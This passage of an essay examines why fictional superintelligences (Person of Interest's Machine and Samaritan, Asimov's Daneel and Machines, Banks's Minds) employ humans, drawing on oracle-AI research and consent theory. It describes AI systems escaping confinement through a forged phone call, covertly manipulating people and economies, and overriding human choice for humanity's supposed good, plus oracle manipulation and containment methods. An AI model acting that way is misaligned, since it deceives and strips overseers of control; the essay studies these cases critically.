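Finch's restrictions on the Machine end in stages. Late in the second season, Decima attacks the Machine with a virus based on Finch's code, not knowing that he hid something in it that lets the Machine defend itself. By the time Finch reaches the nuclear site where the government keeps the Machine, the room is empty. The Machine has phoned the caretaker, posing as the official in charge, and had its own staff ship it away piece by piece.

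The Machine also gets better at conversation. TV Obsessive traces its progress from bare numbers to messages made of stock voice clips, then to speaking through Root, its "analog interface", and then to whole sentences on a screen. In the fifth season Finch rebuilds the Machine as an open system that keeps its memories and answers questions, though he later closes it again. After Samaritan's operatives kill Root, the Machine speaks in her voice.

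The Machine uses more people as its limits are removed, which suggests that the limits don't explain why it uses them. Once it is free, it gives Root a stream of missions and false identities, hires workers to install its hardware on the power grid, and sets up the second team. By the finale it can drive cars by remote control, but it still hires snipers to rescue Reese from three corrupt policemen.

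Samaritan shows this more clearly, because Finch never had a chance to restrict it. Greer, who runs Decima, sells it to a senator as a system that, unlike the Machine, will do what the government tells it. Nussbaum describes Samaritan as an open system that gives its operators everything it collects and every conclusion it reaches. It still depends on people. It recruits them through an online treasure hunt, which attracts a clever, grieving young woman named Claire Mahoney, and it takes over a small town's government to hide a factory making brain implants that help it control its operatives.

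The Machine and Samaritan both employ humans, but only the Machine has Finch's limits, so the limits can't be the main reason. Both need people mainly because they have no bodies, and engineering could change that. The limits do explain what kind of work the humans do. Finch's team has to investigate and make judgements because the Machine tells it so little. Samaritan's operatives mostly carry out instructions. Its use of brain chips shows that it doesn't want their judgement, so good robots would suit it better.

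A machine can also use its human agents to get around the limit that made it need them. Finch set up the Machine so that, apart from a cyber-attack, only someone with physical access to the hardware could change its code. That protects it from a distant hacker, but not from anyone who can give orders to the people in the building. One forged telephone call was enough to get the entire system moved. A built-in limit is therefore a solid reason to use human agents only if it also covers what the machine can get those agents to do, and neither Finch nor the Tessier-Ashpools built such a limit.

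### Machines that only answer questions

Philosophers have argued about a real version of Finch's design. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then all at Oxford, published *Thinking Inside the Box*, a paper on "oracle AI", a system that only answers questions. Bostrom returned to the idea in his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

The case for an oracle is that people keep control of the actions. Engineers can cut the machine off from the internet and from every motor and switch, and have someone read each answer before anyone acts on it. Even an oracle that nobody trusts could be useful for problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as mathematical proofs. Finch's numbers are a little like this, because Reese can check one by following the person it identifies. Wiping the oracle's memory between questions would also make it harder for it to carry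 out a plan over many answers, so Finch's midnight erasure is a sensible precaution, though also cruel.

An oracle, an AI that can only answer questions, could still manipulate the people it talks to. Partly for this reason, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would remain dangerous. They had some evidence from Yudkowsky, who had played a boxed AI in typed conversations with volunteers determined not to let him out. He says three of the five let him out. He has kept the conversations secret, so it is unclear how he persuaded them, but a superintelligent AI would presumably be more persuasive than he was.

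Finch would share Bostrom's other worry, that even an oracle that behaves perfectly gives enormous power to whoever asks the questions, and that person may misuse it. The oracle's goals matter too, because one whose only goal is to be right might try to seize more computers to think with, or might prefer answers that make themselves come true.

A person who checks each of the oracle's answers and often says no is a real safeguard, but one who follows its instructions step by step lets it act through him. People tend to drift from checking to obeying as the oracle keeps turning out to be right. Shaw had already reached that point when she proposed shooting McCourt. Developers have in any case gone well beyond systems that only answer questions, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents they were testing had exceeded their permitted scope and broken into real organisations'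 systems.

Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed two safer designs in *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017). One, the low-bandwidth oracle, may choose only from a short list of answers that its makers have judged safe in advance. Finch's channel is similarly narrow, but nobody could vet all eight million possible answers, and McCourt's number would have looked as harmless as any other.

Their counterfactual oracle handles McCourt's case better. The system occasionally erases an answer at random before anybody reads it, waits to see what happens, and scores the oracle only on those erased answers. Since the oracle gets no score for answers that people see, it has no incentive to influence them, and it scores best by predicting what would happen if nobody read its answer. Hansen's number would still have come up, because her gang didn't need a phone call to go after Wheeler, but McCourt's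 would not, because nobody was going to kill him without the call.

The system would be uncomfortable to run. If Finch erased one number in a hundred (an invented rate), he would have to leave one person to be murdered for every 99 he had a chance to save, and he could never find out who in time to help.

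## Decisions reserved for humans

Finch kept his Machine almost silent partly so that people would go on making the decisions. Nobody silences Asimov's R. Daneel Olivaw, who by the end of the series is nearly twenty thousand years old, can read and adjust minds, and has secretly steered a galactic empire. Yet, partly because of the rules in his brain, Daneel arranges for a man called Golan Trevize to decide the future of the human species.

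### The Laws, and the law above them

Asimov first set out all Three Laws of Robotics in "Runaround" (1942). The First Law forbids a robot to harm people or stand by while they come to harm. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect its own existence unless that conflicts with either of the other two.

The Laws act like forces in a robot's brain, and two of them can cancel out. In "Runaround", two engineers on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium, which they need to survive the heat. Encyclopedia.com's guide to *I, Robot* describes Speedy wandering as if drunk, singing Gilbert and Sullivan. His orders pull him towards the selenium and the danger there pushes him back, so he circles at the distance where the two balance. The engineers free him by putting their own lives at risk, which triggers the First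 Law.

Daneel begins to suspect a higher law after the death of Elijah Baley, his old detective partner. Fandomania's *The Fourth Robot Novel* quotes Baley's last speech to him, which compares an individual life to "one thread in the tapestry" of humanity. In *Robots and Empire*, Daneel concludes that if humanity matters more than any individual, some law must outrank the First Law. Under what he calls the Zeroth Law, a robot may not harm humanity or, through inaction, allow humanity to come to harm. Looper's *Foundation Season 3* points to an early sign of the change, when Daneel saves the robot Giskard instead of a nearby human.

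Giskard, who can read and alter minds, is the first to act on the new law. Two Spacers, Amadiro and Mandamus, plan to make the Earth's crust radioactive, Amadiro within years and Mandamus over many decades. Giskard alters Amadiro's mind to stop him, then lets Mandamus go ahead with the slow version because he believes that people will settle the galaxy only if they have to leave Earth. The decision destroys him, because he has harmed human beings and can't be sure that humanity will gain by it. Before his brain fails, he passes his mental powers to Daneel.

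The critic David Langford, reviewing the novel for *White Dwarf*, said that the Zeroth Law roughly means "the end justifies the means", and complained that Asimov didn't seem worried about this. That is a little unfair, since the first robot to use the law dies as a result.

### A harm that nobody can measure

In *Foundation and Earth*, Trevize asks the robot Daneel how robots decide what injures humanity as a whole. Daneel admits that in practice they never could, because an injured person is a concrete object while humanity is "an abstraction."

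The wording of the Zeroth Law makes this worse. Suppose Giskard thinks there is a 30% chance that poisoning the Earth will harm humanity and a 40% chance that leaving it alone will (both figures are invented). If the law bans any risk of harm, by action or inaction, it bans both options. If it requires him to take the smaller risk, he should let the poisoning go ahead. But if he is wrong about which risk is smaller, he will have ruined a planet and increased the danger to humanity.

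So Daneel needs forecasts. He and Giskard had imagined a mathematics of human behaviour, and thousands of years later Hari Seldon develops it as psychohistory. It treats people much as physics treats a gas, whose pressure is steady even though no one can predict the motion of a single molecule. If *N* people act independently, chance variations in their total behaviour, as a fraction of that total, shrink in proportion to 1/√*N*. For a quadrillion people, 1/√*N* is about three parts in a hundred million.

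People don't act independently, and one leader can push billions of them the same way. Asimov shows this failure through the Mule, a mutant who controls emotions and whom Seldon's mathematics didn't foresee. Reger (2025), in *Political Centralization in the Asimovian Canon*, calls him "anti-Psychohistory", a great man in a system that has no place for one.

Psychohistory also requires that people not know its predictions, because they might then behave differently. Daneel can therefore use it to protect humanity only if people remain unaware of those predictions, which makes it hard for him to ask their permission.

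### Seldon is steered

Daneel gets the mathematics by trickery. In *Prelude to Foundation*, Seldon, a young mathematician visiting the Empire's capital, Trantor, thinks his idea, psychohistory, has no practical use. A journalist, Chetter Hummin, warns him that the Emperor's powerful minister, Eto Demerzel, is after him. Hummin also tells him that the Empire is dying and that only a working psychohistory could help. Seldon flees from one district of Trantor to another, protected by a historian, Dors Venabili. At the end he learns that Hummin and Demerzel are both Daneel. Dors, whom he later marries, is a robot too.

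Seldon makes real choices about the mathematics, but Daneel rigs his decision to take it on by playing both the threat and the rescuer. Daneel does this because the robots haven't managed to finish the theory themselves, a doubtful capability gap for a machine that has had thousands of years to work on the problem.

In *Forward the Foundation*, the robot Demerzel steps down and offers Seldon his post. A human now advises the Emperor, although he was chosen by a robot and is married to another.

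The Science Fiction Review's *Daneel Olivaw, Guardian of Humanity* offers a kinder view. Even with the Zeroth Law, Daneel finds it a great strain to harm a few people for the sake of many, so he works out the smallest adjustment that will produce the result he wants. On this view, nudging Seldon is better than ruling the galaxy openly. But keeping the adjustment small doesn't mean Daneel has permission to make it.

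### What Trevize adds

Trevize's position is different, because Daneel does leave a decision to him. *Foundation's Edge* takes place about five centuries after Seldon set up two Foundations to shorten the dark age he foresaw. The First Foundation has become a military power. The Second is a secret group who use mental powers to keep history on Seldon's course. The third contender is Gaia, a planet on which everything, living or not, shares one consciousness. Daneel turns out to have been behind Gaia as well.

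Gaia brings its own representatives together with those of the First and Second Foundations in a deadlock, and asks Trevize to break it through his ship's computer. He can give the galaxy to either Foundation or to Gaia, which would spread its shared mind everywhere and become Galaxia. He chooses Gaia, partly because Galaxia would take so long to form that people could still undo the choice if it proved wrong, which isn't true of the other two options.

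Trevize doesn't much like his own answer, and he spends the next novel looking for Earth, hoping to learn why he gave it. Amazing Stories' *The Foundation Trilogy Reread* describes him as "the man who is always right" but who doesn't know why. Daneel and Gaia could want him for better judgement than their own, for permission, or for a way out of the Laws.

Officially, Trevize is chosen for his judgement. According to The Science Fiction Review, Daneel searched painstakingly for somebody who always made the right decision. As with Banks's Referers, the perfect record could be luck. His earlier decisions were also of a different sort from this one. If he keeps guessing correctly where enemy ships are hiding, he is probably worth asking about the next ship, but no earlier success could show that he is good at deciding whether people should give up their separate minds.

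Trevize eventually argues that Seldon's mathematics can't protect humans from invaders from another galaxy, because it assumes that humans are the only intelligent species. Reger quotes his conclusion that Galaxia, which "cannot be turned against itself", is the only true defence. This is a fair point about psychohistory, but Daneel hardly needed Trevize to make it. According to the Science Fiction Review, Baley had worried about aliens thousands of years earlier, and Daneel took Baley's opinions very seriously.

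*Foundation's End* (2008), a fan's outline for the last novel that Asimov never wrote, suggests that Daneel needs Trevize's permission to create Galaxia. Daneel never quite absorbed the Zeroth Law and must still obey humans, so he arranged for Trevize to make the choice. Trevize then decides that imposing Galaxia on people without asking them would be a crime, and Daneel can't go ahead. The outline takes permission seriously by letting Trevize withdraw it.

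Strictly, the Laws shouldn't let permission work like that. Orders come under the Second Law, which yields to the First, so a robot must refuse an order that would hurt people. An order can make a difference only when the higher laws are balanced. If Daneel can't tell whether humanity would suffer more with Galaxia or without it, the Zeroth Law pushes him equally in both directions, and he is stuck like Speedy. An order from one human would then be enough to get him moving, even though the Second Law is weaker.

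Asimov doesn't describe the mechanism this way, but it fits the plot well. It explains why Daneel needs an instruction from a human and why one human is enough. It would also make Trevize much less important than he seems, because a cleverer Daneel with better forecasts would see that one future was safer than the other and would no longer need Trevize to choose. Daneel would then have a reason to ask only if people were entitled to decide.

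### Picking the person who picks

Daneel steers Trevize into making the choice but doesn't tamper with his mind to determine what he chooses. Gaia wants Trevize for his "untouched" mind. Daneel's restraint limits his control less than it seems to, because he can influence the outcome by choosing who decides.

Asimov's galaxy holds quadrillions of people. Even if only one person in a million would choose Galaxia (an invented and pessimistic figure), a population of one quadrillion would include a billion who would. Daneel, a robot who reads minds, would only have to find one of them and ask. According to the novels, he looked for a man who was always right, not one who would say yes. Nobody else in the story can check this, and Daneel had been working towards Galaxia for a very long time.

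The robots and Gaia also arranged the options. Trevize can't choose to leave the galaxy alone, or to tell everybody and let them vote. After he decides, Gaia alters the memories of the First Foundation's mayor and the Second Foundation's envoy, who go home believing that they have won small victories and that Gaia doesn't exist. The quadrillions of people who will become part of Galaxia never learn that there was a choice.

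Trevize is still responsible for his answer. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that a person can be responsible for a choice even if someone else was ready to force it, as long as the other person never stepped in. Trevize acted for his own reasons, so he passes this test. But being responsible for the choice doesn't mean he had the authority to make it, since he is a councilman from one planet and no one outside it has ever voted for him.

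Daneel had centuries to arrange a fairer method. Ancient Athens filled most of its public offices by lot, which made it hard for anyone to plant a favourite. Daneel could have drawn a few thousand names the same way, asked the rival Foundations to help write the question, and added "none of these" to the list of options.

His last plan in the series gives another reason to doubt that he puts consent first, since it relies on a child instead of an adult. His brain is failing and he can't build a new one, so he wants to merge with the mind of Fallom, a child whom Trevize's party rescued on the planet Solaria, and use the extra time to see Galaxia through.

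### One voter and four Machines

Thirty years before the meeting on the Moon, Asimov wrote two short stories in which people only appear to decide. In "Franchise" (1955), the United States has replaced elections with a computer called Multivac. In 2008 it names Norman Muller, of Bloomington, Indiana, as Voter of the Year. The law requires him to accept, and he fears that everyone will blame him if the government turns out badly.

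Multivac already has most of the information it needs. The Forward's *How sci-fi visionary Isaac Asimov foresaw the madness of our forthcoming election* explains that Multivac questions Muller only to "check certain imponderable attitudes of mind". The questioning takes three hours, and the question he remembers afterwards is what he thinks about the price of eggs, though he doesn't know what eggs cost. He never names a candidate, but he ends the day proud that the citizens have exercised their right to vote through him.

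Muller may have had far more influence than a real voter. The statistician Andrew Gelman, with Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin, estimated that an average American had about one chance in 60 million of deciding the 2008 presidential election. If Multivac's result was close, a different remark about eggs could have elected somebody else. But Muller couldn't direct that influence, because he had no way of knowing which remark would help which candidate. A real voter at least knows which candidate their vote helps.

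The system has the merit of being public. Everybody knows how Multivac works, and the legislature presumably adopted it by law. It would be hard to remove, though, because a government opposed to Multivac could be elected only if Multivac declared it the winner.

"The Evitable Conflict" (1950) reverses the arrangement. Its officials keep their titles, offices and right to refuse. By 2052 the world has four Regions, and a supercomputer called a Machine plans the economy of each. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, notices small errors in the plans. The people they harm tend to belong to the Society for Humanity, which opposes the Machines. He suspects the Society of ignoring the Machines' instructions in order to discredit them.

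Susan Calvin, a robot psychologist, tells him that the errors are deliberate. The Machines have worked out that humanity needs them, so they are quietly moving their enemies out of positions of influence. They have also allowed for disobedience, since each time an executive ignores a Machine's advice, it gains more data about him.

If an executive always cuts the recommended output by a fraction *d*, the Machine can reach its target *T* by recommending *T*/(1 − *d*). Suppose the target is 900 tonnes of steel and he always trims 10%. The Machine recommends 1,000, he cuts that to 900, and he believes he has overruled it. He does decide independently, but the Machine can predict his decision, so it doesn't change the outcome.

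Byerley, who holds the most powerful human office in the world, may himself be a robot. In an earlier story, a political rival accuses him of being one, and Asimov never settles the matter.

The Machines hide what they are doing because the truth would upset people. Byerley is horrified, but Calvin is delighted and tells him that people never controlled their future anyway, because wars and economic forces they didn't understand always had. Reger places Daneel in the same tradition, as another paternal figure who protects humanity from itself. He also shows that Asimov had some sympathy with this tradition. In a 1987 editorial, Asimov wrote that either a distant bureaucrat or the neighbourhood bully was going to govern him, and that "I vote for the distant bureaucrat."

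Calvin's argument has a gap, which the political philosopher Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) helps to identify. Pettit holds that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, even if the master never interferes, because the master could do so whenever he liked. A drought may ruin a farmer, but a drought isn't anybody's decision. A Machine that ruins him has decided to do it, he can't appeal, and he doesn't even know that there is anything to appeal against. (Asimov, at least, was proposing to vote.)

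### Being right and being entitled

The idea that those who know best should rule goes back at least to Plato, who compared democracy to a ship whose quarrelling sailors ignore the only person who can navigate. A superintelligence seems to be the perfect navigator. If the only reason to let people decide were that they decide well, that reason would disappear once a machine decided better.

David Estlund's *Democratic Authority* (2008) gives the best-known reply to the claim that whoever knows best should decide: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A surgeon who knows that an operation is right for you still needs your consent, and becoming more skilful does not give the surgeon the right to operate without it. Entitlement therefore differs from the capability gaps in these stories, which shrink as the machine improves.

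Some philosophers think competence affects who should have authority. Jason Brennan argues in *Against Democracy* (2016) that people have a right not to have important decisions made for them incompetently. On this view, a government chosen by voters who know almost nothing about it is unacceptable for the same reason as a verdict from a jury that slept through the trial. Joseph Raz argues in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that authority is normally legitimate when people would act on their own reasons better by following it than by deciding for themselves. A superintelligence could pass that test on many subjects, including drug doses and air traffic control.

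But Raz made an exception for matters where deciding for yourself is more important than deciding correctly. Choosing a spouse is a plausible example, and merging your mind with everyone else's must be another.

Estlund adds that reasonable people disagree about who the experts are. A machine with a long enough track record could settle that disagreement for questions of fact, such as which bridge design will stand. It couldn't do so for questions about what people should want, because people would first have to agree on what counted as success. So the entitlement argument is strongest for decisions about goals, and it gives a machine little reason to have people vote on bridge designs.

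Suppose a hospital computer is right 99% of the time when it predicts that a patient will agree to an operation. If surgeons stopped asking and operated on 1,000 patients whom it expected to agree, about ten would undergo surgery they would have refused. Perfect prediction would prevent those mistakes, but most people would still object to being operated on without being asked. This suggests that consent is both information about what a patient wants and an act, which the patient must perform before the surgeon is allowed to operate.

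A machine that can shape the answer is a more serious problem, because the act of deciding then loses its value. Consent counts for little when it rests on a lie, as with Zakalwe, or when a patient had no real alternative. In 1748 David Hume used the lack of alternatives to argue against the theory that people agree to be governed by staying in their country. He compared this to saying that a man carried on board ship asleep consents to the captain's rule, although he could leave only by jumping into the sea. A superintelligence could lie better than any government and arrange alternatives more cleverly. It could even shape the answer without noticing, by explaining its preferred option more clearly than the rest.

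Banks's Culture comes closer than Asimov's galaxy to avoiding this. In his 1994 essay, anyone can propose a ballot on any subject, and every citizen, human or machine, has one vote. When the Culture went to war with the Idirans, a Peace Faction broke away and took no part, an option nobody inside Galaxia will have. The Minds are presumably very persuasive before a vote, and Special Circumstances blackmailed Gurgeh without a ballot. But the Culture's decisions belong to everyone they affect, including the machines, so they are shared with humans, not reserved for them.

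Consent justifies only some of the human characters in these stories. Only the people who will live with a decision are entitled to make it. A machine that respects this needs voters, jurors and patients, but consent gives it no reason to employ a spy. It also has to ask the right people, because Trevize can't consent for another planet any more than your neighbour can consent to your operation. Trevize travels the galaxy to find out whether he was right, which gives the novel a plot, but the robots could have sent him the information.

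### What AI developers say about it

Companies that build AI now publish documents about which decisions should stay with people. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) describes the character and values the company wants its models to have. The company asks them not to undermine people's ability to oversee and correct AI during the current period, even when they are confident they know better. They may object openly or refuse to take part, but they shouldn't lie, sabotage the work or try to escape.

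Under the constitution, a model that finds itself persuaded to help someone gain outsized power should treat that as a sign that its reasoning has gone wrong. This is nearly the opposite of the Zeroth Law, under which Giskard reasons his way to a conclusion about humanity's good and acts on it in secret.

The document's main argument is that training is imperfect, so a model could have bad values without knowing it, and people need to be able to notice and fix the fault. This argument doesn't depend on entitlement. It would no longer apply if people could reliably check a model's values, so the document expects AI to be given more freedom as trust grows. It is more cautious about giving AI power that nobody could take back.

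The constitution discusses legitimacy in relation to people or groups who might use AI to seize power. Its criteria are whether they are gaining power through a process that others recognise as fair, whether courts or elections can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. Daneel would do badly on all three criteria. OpenAI's equivalent document, the *Model Spec*, has stated since 2025 that humanity should control how AI is used and how its behaviour is shaped, which sounds more like a claim about who is entitled to decide.

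It is less certain whether people will use that control. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, which Anthropic published in February 2026, examines how people use its coding tool, Claude Code, which can ask for approval before it acts. New users let it run without asking in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they were still paying attention. They had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in, which works as long as they can still tell when something is going wrong.

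## Work given to humans because they need to be useful

In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, the Minds sometimes leave a job to humans, even though the Minds could do it faster and better, because those humans would be worse off with nothing to do. Parents let a four-year-old stir the cake mixture for the same reason, although it takes longer.

### The urge not to feel useless

Banks set out the idea in his 1994 essay on the Culture. Machines too simple to be conscious do nearly all the work, so the Culture exploits nobody, and human labour has become a sort of hobby. But people who hate being exploited also hate feeling useless. The Culture therefore adjusts how much supervision its factories need according to how many people want to supervise them.

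Contact meets the rest of the need. Banks thought that people free from hunger, disease and fear would find mere enjoyment "a slightly empty existence", so Contact's good works let them feel "vicariously useful". Most can only feel useful vicariously because there are thirty trillion of them. If ten thousand less developed worlds each had room for a thousand human agents (both figures are invented), there would be ten million posts, or one for every three million citizens. Everyone else would have to take pride in the agents from home, as people do in their country's doctors in a war zone.

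A passage from *Consider Phlebas*, which Yudkowsky quotes in *Amputation of Destiny*, calls "the urge not to feel useless" the one desire the Culture can't satisfy from within itself, and describes good works as the "sole justification" for its comfortable life. In the novel, both humans and machines have this urge. In Banks's essay "A Few Notes on the Culture", published seven years later, the AIs mostly want new experiences instead, and the galaxy offers plenty. This makes it easier to see why a Mind would share the work, since Minds that needed to feel useful as badly as humans do might keep the best missions for themselves.

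Banks told Conyers that humans give the Minds "a reason to live and something to do". In a speech quoted in Goodreads' *Look to Windward Quotes*, for example, the Hub, the Mind that runs the Orbital in *Look to Windward*, remembers killing people eight hundred years earlier and says it will spend the rest of its existence protecting the fragile inhabitants for as long as they need it. This explains why a Mind would want humans to look after, but hardly why it would send them into danger. Banks's remark that machines do everything better except be human doesn't explain that either, since he concluded that humans should stop competing and concentrate on being human.

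The need to be useful is probably real. *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley, Lane and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment with 745 people in refugee camps in Bangladesh. Some received weekly cash, some received a job that paid the same amount, and the rest formed a control group. The job improved people's wellbeing much more than the cash did, and 66% of the workers were willing to carry on for a while without pay. But the refugees had very little else to do, while a Culture citizen has games, parties and three or four centuries to learn new skills, so the result may not carry over.

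Some of Banks's characters doubt that leisure and other people's good works can fill a life. In *Why the Culture Wins*, the philosopher Joseph Heath (2017) argues that the Culture's AIs have taken over the work of specialists and left humans with nothing but pleasure. On his reading, this is why Horza, the shape-changer in *Consider Phlebas*, prefers the Idirans, whose fanaticism at least makes their actions matter to them. Quotewise reproduces a passage from *Look to Windward* in which Ziller, an exiled Chelgrian composer, says that some tourists travel in constant hope and disappointment, while the more honest ones travel for relief from the feeling that they ought to feel fulfilled.

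### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky thinks that good works can't justify the lives of the Culture's humans. *Amputation of Destiny* begins by describing those lives. Their games are enormously complicated but have no lasting consequences. A citizen who wants something asks a Mind, which provides it and never tells them to work it out for themselves. People don't seem to get any cleverer as they age, and after about four centuries they die, usually by choice.

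His next example is C. S. Lewis's *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*, in which four children help the godlike lion Aslan free Narnia from a witch. Aslan gathers the army before they arrive and defeats the witch himself, so the children contribute little. Yudkowsky thinks the plot would make more sense without the lion, and that the Minds spoil the Culture in the same way. He asks readers to imagine having the Culture's health, wealth and freedom without any Minds to take over as the main characters. He says that anyone who objects that the wealth depends on the Minds has admitted that they are a necessary evil.

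Yudkowsky then attacks the idea that good works justify the Culture's way of life. He argues that a life good enough in itself wouldn't need justifying, so if good works are the Culture's only justification, somebody ought to improve its way of life. Rescuing people can't give life a lasting meaning either, because the job ends when nobody is left to rescue. The Minds could also do it better and faster, so it doesn't justify the humans' existence. Yudkowsky rejects "cute little roles that any Mind could do better in a flash" as a source of meaning.

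His point about justification works better against the novel than against Banks's later essay. A life can be good in itself and still include a duty to help strangers, and the essay's "slightly empty" is a much milder complaint than the novel's claim that the life has no other justification. The galaxy is also unlikely to run out of people to rescue. The more worrying problem is that a civilisation that needs good works has a stake in other people's troubles. Jacobs similarly concludes that a society without struggles of its own will always have to find them outside.

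The Culture is advanced enough to Sublime, which means leaving the material universe for a higher form of existence, but it puts off doing so for the sake of this work. Banks told Roberts that the Culture has decided to stay for a while and make the physical universe a better place, because Subliming is ultimately selfish.

### Keeping the Minds off the field

Yudkowsky suggests either keeping superintelligences off the humans' playing field or giving human-level people a different emotional makeup, so that living alongside Minds doesn't bother them. For people already alive, he prefers the first. They would gradually become more intelligent, at a pace that was good for them, and eventually decide for themselves what sort of galaxy to create. New people could start out as Minds, or with a temperament that didn't leave them feeling overshadowed.

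Yudkowsky also wants the first superintelligence to be unconscious, if possible, because nobody can undo the creation of a new kind of sentient being. But an unconscious machine could take over all the rescuing as thoroughly as a Mind could, unless it held back. Yudkowsky doesn't want it to hold back when somebody is in danger, and he says people should be rescued as fast as possible. In his version, the machine handles emergencies and humans do the slower work of shaping their future.

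One commenter on the essay objected that at least one person would want to become a Mind immediately and could then make everyone else's efforts unnecessary. Yudkowsky answered that some controlling power could isolate people who grew too fast, or slow the rate at which they experienced time. Another commenter replied that people care how fast they run, so society would split into groups that could hardly talk to one another. Another thought humans needed the Minds to protect them from conquerors. Any such arrangement needs an enforcer at least as strong as the strongest player, so a superintelligence would still exist, but as a referee. People would probably resent that much less than a superintelligence that competed with them.

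### The picnic on the summit

In *Look to Windward*, Ziller raises a similar worry with the Hub, asking why he should write symphonies if a Mind can write ones like his. In the exchange, as quoted on Goodreads, the Hub replies that Ziller is the one who gets the feeling of achievement. When Ziller asks what the point is for his listeners, the Hub says they would know that one of their own species had written the music.

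The Hub then compares him to a mountain climber. Some people spend days in pain and danger getting to a summit, only to find friends who have come by aircraft and are having a picnic. The climbers could have flown too, if all they wanted was the view. "It is the struggle that they crave," the Hub says. (Good manners require the people who flew to admire the climbers and share the food.)

The Hub's argument is convincing, though limited. People still play chess, as one of Yudkowsky's readers noted. Banks told Roberts that people in the Culture make art because they find it fulfilling, knowing that almost any Mind could do it better. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), which Heath uses to describe life in the Culture, the philosopher Bernard Suits defines playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer who carried the ball to the hole and dropped it in wouldn't be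 playing golf. Thomas Hurka built on this in *Games and the Good* (2006), arguing that succeeding at something difficult is valuable even when the goal itself is trivial.

But the Hub is talking about music and mountains, where the struggle and most of the risk are the climber's own. If there is an injured man on the summit, a team that leaves the helicopter behind for the sake of the climb is doing something terrible, because the rescue isn't a game to him.

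### Wanting to help

A better reply on behalf of human rescuers is that people want to have helped the flood victims, as well as to see them safe. Few people would call a surgeon's work meaningless because a colleague could have done the operation just as well. Her patient still owes her his life. Most jobs are similar, in that someone else could have done the work.

Yudkowsky could answer that the surgeon down the corridor has patients of his own, so the first surgeon's work frees him to treat someone else. A Mind that hands over a rescue saves almost no time, as with the widgets, and the human does the job worse. The comparison with surgeons holds only when the substitute is no better than the person doing the work and has other things to do.

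In *The Goods of Work (Other Than Money!)* (2016), Anca Gheaus and Lisa Herzog list four things people can get from work: excellence, a contribution to society, community and recognition. The Minds' superiority most threatens the contribution to society. A human team can still become very good at running a field hospital, enjoy one another's company and earn the admiration of people who know how hard the work is. But a mountaineering club could offer the same three goods, so only the contribution gives anyone a reason to run a field hospital instead.

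Wanting to help also has to give way to the needs of the person in trouble. A father wants to save his drowning son, but if a lifeguard is closer, he shouts for the lifeguard. If he insisted on swimming out himself, he would be putting his wish to be the rescuer ahead of his son's life.

### When only one person will do

In Banks's *Excession*, an ancient and apparently all-powerful object appears at the edge of the Culture's space. Some Minds want help from the *Sleeper Service*, a ship with a secret war fleet. The ship insists that Genar-Hofoen come aboard because it hopes to reconcile him with his former lover, Dajeil, who lives there alone. About forty years earlier, each had become pregnant by the other, which is possible because Culture people can change sex. He was unfaithful, and she attacked him and killed the child he was carrying. She has kept her own pregnancy suspended ever since.

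The ship can't have that conversation for Genar-Hofoen, because he is the one who betrayed Dajeil. It could build a perfect double of him, but then she would be making peace with something the ship controlled. It could alter her memories, though Minds find even reading people's thoughts disgusting. His job therefore passes the test however capable the ship is, as long as the ship cares about what really happens between the two of them. Yudkowsky's objection doesn't apply, because being better at conversation wouldn't make a Mind the man she loved. Apologies, testimony and being somebody's father also depend on a particular person.

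Such jobs depend on a person's past, so a Mind can't hand them out to citizens who feel useless. Genar-Hofoen doesn't want this one. He prefers the company of the Affront, a cheerfully sadistic alien species, and his reward is a new body that makes him one of them. After talking to him, Dajeil decides to have the baby, so the meeting does some good. But the ship has made its help in a crisis conditional on settling a private quarrel, when it arguably should have dealt with the crisis first.

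### Who pays for the delay

The four questions have odd answers when humans are given work because they need to feel useful. A Mind could do the work itself or build a substitute that passes for human. It could also remove the need by altering people to be happy when idle, which is close to Yudkowsky's second alternative. It does none of these because it cares how human lives go, so this reason for using humans holds however capable the Mind becomes.

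However, acting on that reason allows more suffering the more capable the Mind is. If *N* people are suffering, and a human needs *h* days to help them while the Mind needs *m*, sending the human adds *N*(*h* − *m*) days of suffering. For example, a human envoy could end a famine affecting a million people in 40 days (all the figures are invented).

| Days the Mind would need | Delay from sending the human | Extra days of hunger, over a million people |
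|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 10 million |
| 10 | 30 | 30 million |
| 1 | 39 | 39 million |

The extra hunger can never quite reach 40 million days, but every improvement in the Mind makes the human a worse choice for the starving.

But the Culture's citizens benefit from sending a human. If each of thirty trillion people gets one second of satisfaction from hearing about the envoy's success, the total is about 347 million days, nearly nine times the hunger in the bottom row. Hunger is worse than mild satisfaction is good, but even if it counted for five times as much, the satisfaction would still outweigh it.

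This looks like a reason to distrust the sum. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagines a man trapped under equipment in a television station's transmitter room, suffering painful electric shocks during a World Cup match. Helping him would interrupt the broadcast. Scanlon argues that it would be wrong to wait until the match ended, however many people were watching, because no single viewer would lose anything comparable to what the man is suffering. Citizens who feel vicariously useful are rather like those viewers. Jacobs suggests that the child in Le Guin's Omelas may give the city's contentment its meaning by contrast, and a famine that continued so that the Culture could feel useful would serve the same purpose.

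The war in *Consider Phlebas* raises the problem on a much larger scale. According to the novel's appendix, the Idirans threatened the Culture's sense of purpose more than its survival, and the Culture fought for its own peace of mind. The war killed about 850 billion beings. It wasn't only for the Culture's benefit, since the Idirans were conquering other species who presumably wanted someone to stop them, but wanting to feel useful is still a dreadful reason to start fighting.

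A careful Mind could avoid most of the conflict by doing the urgent part itself. It could end the famine overnight and leave humans to spend the next twenty years helping the survivors run their farms and schools. Nobody would go hungry for longer as a result, and the locals might prefer human neighbours to a machine. It wouldn't make much of an adventure story, though, because thrillers depend on a deadline, and a deadline makes it wrong to send the slower rescuer.

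### Does the worker have to be fooled?

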